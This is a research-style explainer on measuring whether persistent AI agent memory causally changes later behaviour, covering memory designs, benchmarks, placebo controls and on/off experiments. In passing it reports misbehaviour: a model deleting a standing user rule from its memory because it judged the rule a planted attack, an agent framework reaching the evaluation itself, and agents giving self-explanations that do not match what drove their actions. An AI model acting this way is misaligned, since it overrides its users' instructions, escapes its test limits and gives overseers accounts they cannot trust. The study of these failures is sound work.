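# Measuring whether persistent agent memory changes later behaviour

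## How agent memory works and what it means for it to change behaviour

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and calling other programs. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it interprets an instruction, selects an action, observes the outcome and updates its internal state or memory. Many developers now give agents persistent memory, which is information stored outside the model's weights and context window that the agent can read in later sessions. After a failed build, a coding agent might save a note that the tests need a running database. A travel assistant might save a user's request to stop booking early flights. Such notes are meant to change what the agent does later, but finding them in memory does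 not show that they do.

Without persistent memory, a model starts every session in the same state. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything else the model needs for a task has to fit in the context window, the text it can read at one time, and each new session begins with a fresh one. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* that models therefore keep re-deriving the same insights and making the same errors. Longer windows help only to a point, because performance can fall as the text grows. According to the framework paper *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), retraining a model on its own experience takes a lot of computation, can damage other abilities and is hard to reverse. A note in a file has none of these drawbacks. It also suits experiments, because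 a researcher can rewrite one sentence of it without changing the model.

### The four stages

A memory goes through writing, keeping, retrieval and use.

At the writing stage, the agent or a second model working beside it decides what to record and in what form. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair. Later stages cannot recover a detail that was never recorded, and a lucky success can be stored as a general rule.

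After storing entries, memory systems merge duplicates, summarise old entries, correct outdated ones and delete others. Rewriting an entry can drop the conditions under which its lesson held. An entry can also survive unchanged but never be retrieved, because newer entries outrank it in every search. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting".

Retrieval means selecting stored items and placing them in the model's context for the current task. Many systems turn the task and the stored items into numerical vectors and pick the items whose vectors are closest to the task's. Others give the agent a tool for opening files it selects. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, divides retrieval into which records the system selects, how it renders them as text, and how that text reaches the model, which can be in the system prompt, in a hidden message,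 through a tool, or in a workspace file. An experimenter can vary selection, rendering, and delivery separately.

Use is what the model does with the text after receiving it. The model may follow the note, judge that it does not apply, or ignore it. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that, across this family of systems, a retrieved skill, insight or fact is an input to a language model that still decides each step.

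Stored items come in two broad forms. A raw record is a trace of an earlier run, with its observations, actions and results. A distilled lesson is a short rule or summary written from one or more earlier runs. Raw records preserve the circumstances in which something worked, but they are long and full of irrelevant detail. Distilled lessons are compact and may carry over to tasks that look different on the surface, but they lose those circumstances. The distinction matters for measurement because agents often ignore distilled lessons, as *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found.

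### Designs that experiments test

Much of the experimental work uses a few published designs. The oldest is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the agent fails, a model reads the trace and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try instead. The agent's next attempt at the task starts with that reflection in context. The agent keeps only the last one to three reflections to save space. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. Because Reflexion carries lessons between attempts at the same task, it cannot show whether a lesson carries over to a different task.

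In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent first works through a set of training tasks, retrying failures with Reflexion, and saves the runs. A model then compares failed runs with successful ones and maintains a list of insights, which it can add to, edit, upvote or downvote. A new insight starts with a score of two and is removed when its score reaches zero. On a new task, the agent receives the whole list and the most similar successful runs. The prompt therefore contains both distilled lessons and raw records, and an experimenter can alter either one without changing the other.

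*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines, which it calls workflows. A model extracts recurring sub-tasks from successful web sessions and replaces the particulars with placeholders, so that a search for dry cat food becomes a search for any product. Each workflow has a description and a series of steps, each recording the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. When no labelled examples exist, a model judges which of the agent's own runs succeeded. With GPT-4, the method solved 35.5 per cent of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of web errands, compared with 23.5 per cent for the best earlier autonomous agent.

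Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps one document and updates it after each problem. A curator, which can be the same model under a different prompt, decides what to add, revise or remove without seeing the right answers. A variant also looks up similar past problems and updates the document before answering. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o found early on that a short Python program could search all the combinations, then saved the program and kept reusing it. With the same method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program, and its accuracy rose only from 12 to 14 per cent.

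*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores only distilled lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice. A model judges whether a finished run succeeded, then writes strategies from successes and warnings from failures. The system adds these to the store, and for a new task it retrieves the closest matches and inserts them in the agent's system instruction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate on WebArena rose from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent.

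Commercial products tend to use simpler mechanisms. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory called /memories that persists between sessions, where Claude can create, read, edit and delete files. Turning the tool on also adds a system prompt instruction to view the directory before doing anything else and to record progress along the way. That instruction could change behaviour even when the directory is empty, so a difference between runs with the tool on and off may not come from stored memories.

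### Four claims that people run together

"The agent learned from its mistake" can mean that the agent stored the lesson, that it can recall the lesson, that the lesson changed a decision, or that the change helped. Each of the first three can be true without the next being true.

An agent may store a lesson and never retrieve it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had four task-relevant notes, memory tools that worked and written guidance to use them, but made no memory calls in 114 turns. Automatic search can also miss relevant items. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) examined Mem0, a deployed memory system, and found that the evidence that retrieval missed had a median rank of 139 among 291 stored items.

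An agent can score perfectly on a recall test and still act as before, because the test only asks it to state what was stored. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) had a model judge whether agents used the memories that reached their context, based on 8,000 recorded runs of software-repair tasks across three memory systems. The model judged that between 51 and 80 per cent of the relevant entries went unused, depending on the system. There were no comparison runs to show what the agents would have done without those entries, but the share is too large to assume that agents use the memories they receive.

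Memory can also make a decision worse. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had repeatedly paired the word "Tuesday" with doubling a weekly total. A new arithmetic problem kept the wording but explicitly ruled out the doubling. The agent doubled anyway and answered 122, although it recognised in the same response that 61 was correct.

Inferring memory's effect from the final result is no more reliable. In the runs that Xu and colleagues studied, 23.2 per cent of those with beneficial memory use failed, and 5 of the 16 with harmful use succeeded. A memory can improve one step of a task that goes wrong elsewhere, and an agent can recover from bad advice. Even an action that matches a stored lesson is weak evidence that the memory caused it, because the agent may already have planned the action or read the same information in the task.

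### Defining the memory effect

The third claim, that a lesson altered a decision, is about cause, and it needs a comparison. The memory effect is the difference in how often an agent takes an action when only the memory it receives differs:

memory effect = P(action | do(memory = m)) − P(action | do(memory = m′))

Here P is the probability that the agent takes the action, which an experimenter estimates by running the agent many times and counting how often it does. The memory under test is m, and m′ is whatever replaces it in the comparison runs. The model, task, tools and remaining instructions stay the same. If task success replaces the action in the formula, it measures whether the memory helped, which is the fourth claim.

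The word "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal notation and means that the experimenter sets the memory by hand. In *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it means forcing the model to condition on a chosen set of memories. Searching old logs for runs in which the system happened to supply the lesson and comparing them with the rest is misleading, because the task influences both what the system retrieves and how the run turns out. For example, if a system retrieves a warning about setup mainly in projects where setup is difficult, the logs could show more setup errors in runs with the warning than in runs without it, even if the warning prevents errors. Setting the memory by hand breaks the link between the difficulty of the task and the presence of the warning.

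What an experiment tests also depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Placing a memory item directly in the context tests whether the model uses it, while adding the item to the store tests retrieval and use together. Behnam and Wang show that, for a given task, the effect of having an item in the store equals the probability that the system retrieves it multiplied by its effect once retrieved. If adding an item to the store has no measured effect, the item may be useless, or the system may never have retrieved it.

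The choice of m′ determines what the subtraction measures. If m′ is no memory at all, the result is the total effect of adding one, including any effect of the extra text or heading itself. If m′ is a placebo memory, an irrelevant item of the same format and length as the real one, most of that extra effect cancels and the result reflects the lesson's content. If m′ is an empty memory section, with its heading and instructions left in place, the result is the effect of filling it. On Game of 24, GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19 per cent with Dynamic Cheatsheet's instructions and an empty cheatsheet, and 99 per cent with the full system. The full system's gain is therefore 89 points over the plain prompt but 80 over the empty cheatsheet, because the instructions alone account for the other nine.

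Hagar tested how memory affects which news sources agents cite, using both a no-memory control and a placebo. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results, and only a one-sentence memory varied. Naming a publisher that the user likes to read raised that publisher's presence among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. The placebo, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", had no detectable effect, but the choice of baseline still changed one conclusion. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning citations) to +1 (all right-leaning citations), a memory identifying the user as a Democrat moved citations by −0.035 relative to no memory, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. Relative to the placebo, the shift was −0.05 and the interval excluded zero. Effects this small are hard to interpret when a report leaves out its baseline.

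### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A coding agent often skips a required setup step when it starts work on a project. A researcher writes the lesson "Run the setup script before the tests" and gives the agent the same task 100 times under each of three conditions. The placebo is a sentence of similar length and format about the colour of the project's logo.

| Memory in context | Runs in which the agent skips setup |
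|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 |
| Placebo | 38 of 100 |
| Real lesson | 10 of 100 |

The measured action is the mistake, so a useful lesson should give a negative effect. Compared with no memory, the effect is 10 − 40 = −30 percentage points. Compared with the placebo, it is 10 − 38 = −28 points. So 28 of the 30 points come from the lesson's content and 2 from having any memory at all. Those 2 points may well be due to chance, since two batches of 100 runs often differ by that much.

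Suppose the researcher puts the lesson in the store, but the system retrieves it in only half the runs. The agent then skips setup in about 25 runs out of 100, the average of the 10 and 40 per cent rates. The measured effect shrinks from 30 points to 15, although the model responds to the lesson as strongly as before.

None of these figures shows that the change was an improvement. If the project now runs its setup automatically, for example, following the lesson only wastes time.

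### Why the agent's own account does not settle the matter

The invented agent runs the setup script in 90 of 100 runs with the real lesson in context, and in 60 of 100 without any memory. If it writes "I remembered that setup has to come first" in all 90, only about 30 of those statements describe a run that the lesson changed, unless the lesson also led it to skip setup in some runs. The other 60 are just as convincing, because the model can cite a lesson in its context as a reason whether or not the lesson made a difference.

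Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or phrase into a question, then checked separately whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. An insertion can change the answer without being mentioned, or appear in the explanation as a reason without changing the answer. In the two models they tested, each with about eight billion parameters, the correlation between influence and mention was near zero before training. Training the models to make their explanations match the insertions' influence raised it to as high as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training.

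Those are small models, and larger ones do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would change, and larger models' edits succeeded more often. But some prompts made the explanations look more sensible to people while making them less faithful, and the study warns against treating self-explanations as direct access to a model's reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also cautions that asking a model to explain itself may influence the decision it is explaining. An experimenter who wants the agent's account should therefore ask for it after the action, and use it as a hint about which memory to change in the next set of runs.

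## What the existing memory benchmarks test

Memory benchmarks differ most in what they score. In a recall test, the agent receives a long history and must state something from it. An action test scores whether the agent takes the right action in a task where that action depends on something stored earlier. A task-stream test runs the agent through an ordered series of tasks while its memory accumulates, and measures whether it does better on the later ones. A good recall score is evidence that the agent stored a lesson and can state it. Testing whether the lesson changed a decision, or helped, requires an action test or a task-stream test, together with comparison runs.

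Most published results come from recall tests. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 systems whose developers had tested them on memory benchmarks. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations, made up 62 per cent of the pairings of system and benchmark. The developers reported no results for any of the 52 systems on tasks that an agent carries out.

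### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo (2024) has ten conversations, each with up to 35 sessions, and 1,986 questions about them. Some questions depend on one session and others on several, and some ask about dates or the order of events. Others have no answer in the conversation, and the system should decline to answer them. LongMemEval (2024) has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, including questions about facts that changed over time. In its smaller version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

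The best systems now answer nearly all of these questions correctly. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) report that their company's system scored 93.6 per cent on LoCoMo and 95.6 per cent on LongMemEval. A model can answer much of LoCoMo without a memory system. In *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.8 per cent with the whole conversation in its prompt and 89.2 per cent with the paper's memory system. A memory system can help more with the longer histories of LongMemEval-S, where the same system scored 92.2 per cent, 16 points ahead of the next best.

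Published scores are hard to compare, even as measures of recall. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026) reports 91.8 per cent on LongMemEval for BiDE-Mem. With a different model writing the answers, BiDE-Mem scored 84.6 or 88.4 per cent on LongMemEval-S, depending on which model graded them. That paper and *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) leave out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions and report on the other 1,540. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) notes that simple questions dominate LoCoMo, so an overall average can hide weak reasoning.

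The larger problem is that a recall question removes the hardest part of using a memory, which is noticing that it applies. From "What did the user say about early flights?", the agent can infer that something relevant is in the store and which words to search for. Given "Book me a flight to Oslo on Friday", it has to consider that a preference might exist, find it, and reject the cheapest fare because of it. An agent could answer the recall question correctly every time and still book the 6 a.m. flight. The InMind benchmark addresses this gap between knowing a preference and using it.

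The questions also rarely require combining memories from many sessions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) found that 94 per cent of LoCoMo's questions and 85 per cent of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions. But a user's working habits may become clear only over dozens of sessions.

Huang and colleagues tested the same memory designs on recall questions from LoCoMo and on household tasks in ALFWorld, and recall scores were a poor guide to task performance. With the model Qwen3-32B, a design that builds a graph of entities and their relations had the highest LoCoMo score of the seven external designs (0.683), and a design that writes linked notes had the lowest (0.452). In ALFWorld, the graph design completed 31 of 134 tasks, the notes design completed 36, and the model without memory completed 30. Differences of five or six tasks could be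 chance, so there is no reason to think that good recall did harm, but the graph design's 23-point lead in recall brought no measurable gain in completed tasks.

### Harder recall tests: MemoryAgentBench, Memora and AMA-Bench

MemoryAgentBench feeds a system a long text in chunks, asks questions after the last chunk, and scores four abilities:

- Accurate retrieval is finding particular facts, here with LongMemEval questions over dialogues of about 355,000 tokens.
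- Test-time learning is sorting new inputs into categories after reading labelled examples scattered through the text.
- Long-range understanding is combining information from the whole text.
- Conflict resolution is answering from the newer of two contradictory statements. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) calls this ability selective forgetting.

These scores should be read separately because they can differ widely for the same system. In Huang and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-32B, a design that stores one-sentence summaries and reopens the relevant pages scored 0.85 on test-time learning and 0.27 on conflict resolution. The conflict resolution score is the relevant one for judging whether an agent will honour a user's correction. Test-time learning comes closest to measuring a change in behaviour, since the stored examples alter how the system classifies new cases. But the correct labels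 for those examples are supplied from outside, so the system never has to learn from its own errors.

Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tests whether a system stops using information that no longer holds. Uddin and colleagues simulated ten users over a week, a month and a quarter, during which the users' preferences, activities and goals changed. The questions ask for facts, for reasoning over several facts, or for recommendations. Each has one list of valid items that the answer must include and another of outdated items that it must leave out. Three models judge every item, and the majority decides. The score is called forgetting-aware memory accuracy, or FAMA:

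FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA)), where λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

MPA is the share of valid items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. N_presence and N_forget are the numbers of valid and outdated items. The max keeps the score from going below zero.

Suppose a user asks for something to read, and the store holds three current preferences and two that the user has dropped. An answer that reflects all three current preferences and one dropped one has an MPA of 1 and an FAA of 0.5. With λ = 2/5 = 0.4, FAMA is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, whereas a score that checked only for current preferences would be 1.0.

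This penalty is mild. Each outdated item lowers the score by one divided by the total number of items on both lists, which is 0.2 here, while each missing valid item lowers it by a third. An agent that uses everything it ever stored, current or not, still gets 0.6. FAA on its own is therefore more useful to readers whose main worry is agents acting on outdated information.

The penalty is still large enough to change rankings. When only valid items counted, the memory systems MemoryOS, A-Mem and Nemori scored about 113, about 112 and 105 out of 300 across the three kinds of question over a month of history. After the penalty, Nemori led with 90, while MemoryOS and A-Mem had about 84 and 82. Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 faulty recommendations by hand and traced 16 to outdated preferences. One agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary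 novels. Recommendations are close to decisions, but Memora still grades written answers.

AMA-Bench replaces the conversations with logs of agents' work, including their actions and tool outputs. This is a useful addition because a coding agent's memory looks much more like a log than a chat. But the benchmark still consists of questions about the log, and the agent never has to take the next step.

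### Mem2ActBench: filling in a tool call from memory

An action test needs tasks that an agent cannot complete properly without the memory. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such tasks. For each one, a model wrote a tool call whose details all came from facts in a pool of 2,029 conversation sessions. Another model then wrote a user request that left those details out, such as "book that flight". A further model tried to reconstruct the call from the request and the tool's documentation alone, and the task stayed in the benchmark only if that attempt failed.

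Experts then checked a random sample of 200 tasks and judged that 91.3 per cent required the memory, so nearly one task in ten may be solvable without it.

The main measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the required details the agent supplied with how many of the supplied details were right. The seven memory systems scored between 22 and 36 with the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, even though the main experiment told the agent which tool to use. Shen and colleagues also varied only the retrieval:

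| Memory in context | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Best of the standard retrieval methods | 30.7 |
| Oracle memory (the correct items, handed directly to the agent) | 53.8 |

Retrieval failures lowered the score by about 23 points here. But the agent also got many details wrong when it had the correct items, and not all of those errors were failures of memory. The most common error was making up a plausible value for a detail the user had never given, when the tool's default was correct.

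The agent easily chose the right tool among unrelated alternatives, but when it had to pick from five tools with similar purposes, it chose correctly 70 per cent of the time, down from 94.5 per cent when it had only one. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so newer models may score much higher, and the comparison between no memory, retrieved memory and oracle memory is worth repeating with them. The benchmark never runs the calls, so it cannot test whether an agent would notice its error and recover.

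### MemoryArena: linked subtasks

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out 701 tasks in which later work depends on earlier work. Each task is a chain of subtasks, about seven on average, and each subtask has its own session. An agent might buy a television in one session and a stand in the next, where the television's size rules out most of the stands. The other tasks are planning group trips, web searches that gain a condition at each step, and derivations from mathematics and physics papers. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent gets right, which means the whole bundle of purchases or travel plan, or the final answer for searches and derivations. The progress score is the share of subtasks done correctly.

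Agents that score close to the maximum on LoCoMo did badly across the five domains. With a small GPT-5 model as the agent, the best memory set-up, a plain search over stored text, averaged a 20 per cent success rate. Keeping the full history in the prompt averaged 16 per cent, Mem0 13 per cent and ReasoningBank 12 per cent. No system completed any of the group-trip tasks.

Full history is the wrong baseline for measuring a memory effect, however, because an agent that can reread its past work also has the information. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) added runs in which nothing carried over. They ran 40 of the shopping tasks through their own software and had a model grade the answers, so their figures are not official MemoryArena scores. Averaged across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the progress score was 0.238 without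 memory, 0.316 with Mem0 and 0.311 with another system, Hindsight. Zhu and Wu count both systems among the strongest reported on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but fewer than 1.5 per cent of runs with either one got all six purchases right.

The average combines very different results across models. Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's progress score from 0.178 to 0.343 but left Gemini 3.5 Flash's unchanged at 0.23. A claim that a memory system "works" on MemoryArena therefore applies only to the model it was tested with.

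Comparing scores across the chain of subtasks is a useful check on whether stored information improves results. At the first purchase there is nothing to remember, so memory should make no difference. In Waseem and colleagues' runs, Mem0 changed the average grade there by only 0.018, well within chance, but the gain was about 0.10 at the second, fourth and sixth purchases. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system whose advantage over no memory grew from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth. This growth is better evidence than any overall score, because a general benefit from extra instructions or text should also appear at the first purchase.

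An agent can score poorly on MemoryArena even when its memory works. Each trip plan has 30 slots with conditions attached, and an agent could remember everything and still fill one incorrectly. In reply to the paper's reviewers, He and colleagues described a test that put the correct results of earlier subtasks into memory, so that early mistakes could not spread. For shopping with one memory system, the score changed by 0.008. Mistakes carried over from earlier subtasks were evidently not the main problem there, but the test does not separate poor retrieval from poor use of what was retrieved, or either from the difficulty of the task.

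Some of the samples are also small. There are only 20 physics tasks, so each one is worth five percentage points. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, compared their company's product with three alternatives. The product solved 12 physics tasks and the full-history baseline solved 9, a difference that could easily be chance. In shopping, the four systems finished one bundle correctly in 600 attempts. The progress score matters more in that domain because success rates so close to zero can't be used to rank memory systems.

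### Context-Bench V2: following rules held in memory

Letta, which sells software for agents with persistent memory, built Context-Bench V2 to compare models for use in such agents. Each test starts with an agent that already has stored instructions, files and past messages, modelled on Letta's own long-running agents. A second model plays the user. Afterwards, a judge model scores the whole exchange against a list of criteria written for that scenario.

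One part of the benchmark, adherence, scores whether the agent follows the rules in its memory, which is very close to testing whether a stored correction changes later behaviour. Letta describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 read a standing rule in its memory, decided it looked like an attack someone had planted, and deleted it. Other parts score whether the agent looks up information it lacks, turns specific feedback into general lessons, and keeps its memory tidy.

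The benchmark is private, so outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or repeat the scoring, and Letta has a commercial interest in the subject. GPT-5.6 Sol is both the judge and one of the models tested, and it ties with Claude Fable 5 for the highest adherence. Judge models can favour their own output, so a second judge is needed to check that result. Letta also does not report runs with the rule removed, which are needed to measure the effect of memory.

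### Task streams

In a task stream, memory has to help with tasks that nobody designed around a particular stored fact. This kind of test is closest to what developers want from memory, but its results are the hardest to interpret. He and colleagues point out that the benchmark Evo-Memory runs independent tasks from existing benchmarks one after another, so an earlier task may hold nothing useful for a later one. If performance stays flat, the memory may have failed, or there may have been nothing to learn. PAST-Bench and Continual Learning Bench are also task streams, and they are relevant to how an agent performs with and without what it has accumulated.

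The ALFWorld experiment in *Harness the Memory* partly avoids the difficulty by starting every system with the same 200 past runs, half successes and half failures. The test tasks resemble those runs but involve different objects and places. With Qwen3-32B, a design based on ReasoningBank, which stores distilled lessons, completed 43 of the 134 tasks. Keyword search over raw records completed 29, about the same as the 30 completed without memory. With two other models, the ReasoningBank design completed only one or two more tasks than the model did without memory.

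The same study found that retrieving more items improved recall but hurt action. On LoCoMo, all four designs tested did better with 20 retrieved items than with one. In ALFWorld, success with distilled lessons fell by about seven percentage points as the number of retrieved items rose from one to five. Huang and colleagues suggest that the additional text draws the model's attention away from the current situation and the list of possible actions. Tuning a memory system on recall scores could therefore make an agent worse at acting.

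### Which benchmarks test updates, conflicts, forgetting and past failures

A memory can fail in ways that a benchmark doesn't test. A table in *Harness the Memory* rates benchmarks on eight demands over the life of a memory. Four matter most for corrections and repeated mistakes: replacing an old value with a new one, resolving contradictions, learning from failed attempts, and forgetting. "Yes" below means that a benchmark tests the demand directly, and "partly" means that it includes the demand only incidentally. BigCodeBench-Hard is a set of 148 programming tasks, run here with a store of earlier solutions and failures.

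| Benchmark | Updates | Conflicts | Past failures | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | No | No | No | No |
| LongMemEval-S | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| MemoryAgentBench: long-range understanding | No | No | No | No |
| MemoryAgentBench: test-time learning | No | No | No | No |
| MemoryAgentBench: conflict resolution | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| ALFWorld with past runs | No | No | Yes | No |
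| BigCodeBench-Hard with past runs | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The benchmarks that test updates directly all measure recall, while those that test learning from failure all measure actions. None of them fully covers the case where a user corrects an agent and wants the old behaviour to stop, because the agent must then both update its memory and act on the update. MemoryArena, which is not in the table, doesn't cover this case either, because He and colleagues designed its tasks so that earlier information stays relevant. Memora covers updates and forgetting more thoroughly than any benchmark in the table, but only in written answers. ImplicitMemBench tests whether behaviour changes without a reminder, which makes it better suited to errors that return.

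No benchmark is marked "yes" for forgetting. Those marked "partly" reward a system for not bringing up an old fact, which it can do while still storing that fact. None of the seven includes an instruction to delete something followed by a check that it is gone, and none scores an agent on finding and repairing a mistake in its own memory.

### Checks to run before trusting a benchmark

Running the agent under test with an empty store and no earlier history in the prompt shows whether it can solve the tasks without memory. If it scores high, the benchmark has little room to show a memory effect. Benchmark developers' filters help, but they depend on the models of the time. Shen and colleagues removed tasks that one model could solve without memory, and He and colleagues removed web searches that an agent could complete in a single interaction. A stronger model may guess answers that those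 models could not, so the check needs repeating for each new agent.

Benchmarks differ in whether the stored item determines the right action. In MemoryArena's shopping tasks, annotators wrote the conditions so that exactly one product fits, which makes a wrong purchase evidence about how the agent used its memory. In ALFWorld, a stored run may suggest a good place to look for a key, but an agent that searches the room in another order also succeeds. A quick test is to put the right item in the agent's context, known as oracle memory, and see how much the score rises. On Mem2ActBench this raised F1 from 10.0 to 53.8, so the stored items clearly matter there. If the score hardly changes, something else limits performance, and a comparison of memory systems on those tasks will mostly show noise.

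Reading the scoring code is the surest way to tell whether a benchmark scores the agent's action. MemoryArena's shopping score depends on which product the agent bought, and Mem2ActBench compares the agent's tool call with a correct one. Memora's judges read an answer. Context-Bench V2's judge reads the whole exchange and may give credit to an agent that cites a rule and then breaks it. When a judge model does the scoring, it helps to find the runs in which the agent mentioned the stored item and check by hand what it did next.

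## Running the same agent with and without its memory

In an on/off comparison, the experimenter runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without persistent memory, then subtracts one result from the other. This is usually the first experiment to run because the experimenter doesn't need to know what the memory contains. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends this design, which it calls a stateful-versus-reset comparison, for isolating what accumulated memory contributes. Most of the work is making sure that nothing else differs between the runs.

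### Setting up the two runs

1. Fix everything the runs share: the exact model version and its settings, the tools, the prompts, the tasks, their order, and the limits on time and tokens.
2. Start every task in a fresh session. If one conversation continues from task to task, the context window carries the past along and the "off" run has a memory after all.
3. Clear every other channel through which information could survive, such as files in the working directory, command history, cached results, database rows and browser logins.
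4. Switch only the memory.
5. Read the logs to confirm that the switch worked. The "on" run should show stored items reaching the model, and the "off" run should show none.

The third step needs the most care when agents can run code. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), which gives coding agents a series of tasks from the same software projects, resets the project to its original state before each task. Otherwise, an agent could find its earlier fix in the code and appear to remember it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which the agent's tools have no network access and can write only to the current game's folder. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) report in *Continual-ARC* that one of the agent frameworks (the software around the model) they tested gained access to the evaluation itself in an early run.

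For the fourth step, wiping the memory is usually better than disabling it. The "off" agent keeps its memory tool and the instructions for using it, and can still write notes, but a script empties the store before the next task. Disabling the tool would also remove those instructions, so the runs would differ in more than the notes.

The fifth step can also reveal faults in the "on" run. Lenton and colleagues report that some built-in skills of one framework, prime-agent, did not load in their runs. A small memory effect in such a run could be due to a broken installation.

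### Choosing what the comparison run receives

A wiped memory is only one possible control, and each control answers a different question.

| The comparison run receives | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No memory and no memory tool | Everything that comes with memory: the notes, the instructions, the tool and the extra text |
| An empty memory section | The effect of filling it, including any effect of simply having more text |
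| A placebo memory | The effect of relevant content compared with irrelevant content of the same length and format |
| The full past transcript | What the memory system gains or loses by selecting and rewriting the past |
| Extra attempts of equal cost | Whether memory is a better use of the budget than trying again |

A placebo that replaces the whole memory store needs as many notes as the real one, of similar length, so that retrieval has something to return. Harmless facts are safer than notes from an unrelated project, which are convenient but can mislead the agent and make the real memory look better than it is.

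Giving the agent the full transcript is a demanding control because the transcript contains everything the memory system could draw on. If the agent does no better with the memory system, summarising and searching have not improved its performance on those tasks, although they may still save money. This control works only while the history fits in the context window.

A gain from memory over a single cheaper attempt can mislead, because writing and reading memory costs money that could pay for extra attempts. Suppose an agent without memory solves half its tasks, and with memory it solves 70 per cent at twice the cost. For the same money, the agent without memory could try every task twice. If the attempts were independent and a reliable check picked out the successes, it would solve 1 − 0.5² = 75 per cent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason each time, so the true figure would be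 lower.

### Freezing the memory or letting it grow

In a growing-memory test, the agent keeps writing notes as it works through the task stream. This resembles ordinary use and covers all four stages, from writing notes to using them. But the task results are no longer independent, because a wrong note after the third task can worsen results on the next forty. Only repeating the whole stream shows how much the result depends on the agent's early notes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) ran each of its streams five times, with some changes of order.

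In a frozen-memory test, the experimenter lets the agent build up a memory, copies it, and starts every test task from that copy. The agent can repeat each task many times, and nothing it does in one test affects another. However, the result applies to that particular copy, and a second stream might have produced better or worse notes. To learn much about the memory system, the experimenter needs to test several copies from separate streams.

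Freezing the memory also hides whether the agent corrects outdated notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A test with frozen memory, run before the change, would have missed this harm.

Continual-ARC combines the two designs. Lenton and colleagues measure the agent while its memory grows, then freeze the memory and give the agent two sets of 100 new puzzles. The agent plays each set four times with the frozen memory, and a copy without memory does the same.

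### Equal gains with different support: PAST-Bench

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, built an on/off comparison into a benchmark for personal agents. It has 26 scenarios made up of 204 episodes, each a task in a fresh session. The scenarios test four abilities:

- Memory (5 scenarios, 41 episodes) is applying a fact, preference or constraint from an earlier session.
- Procedural reuse (8 scenarios, 64 episodes) is repeating a technical routine with its steps in the right order.
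- Information gathering (6 scenarios, 48 episodes) is looking something up at the right moment, when the researchers have already put it in the store.
- Update (7 scenarios, 51 episodes) is using a correction without falling back on the old version.

In one scenario, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the source note. Later, the user asks it to share a note with "the people who should receive it". In one run, the agent sent the note to all four participants, including the observer, without checking the saved rule.

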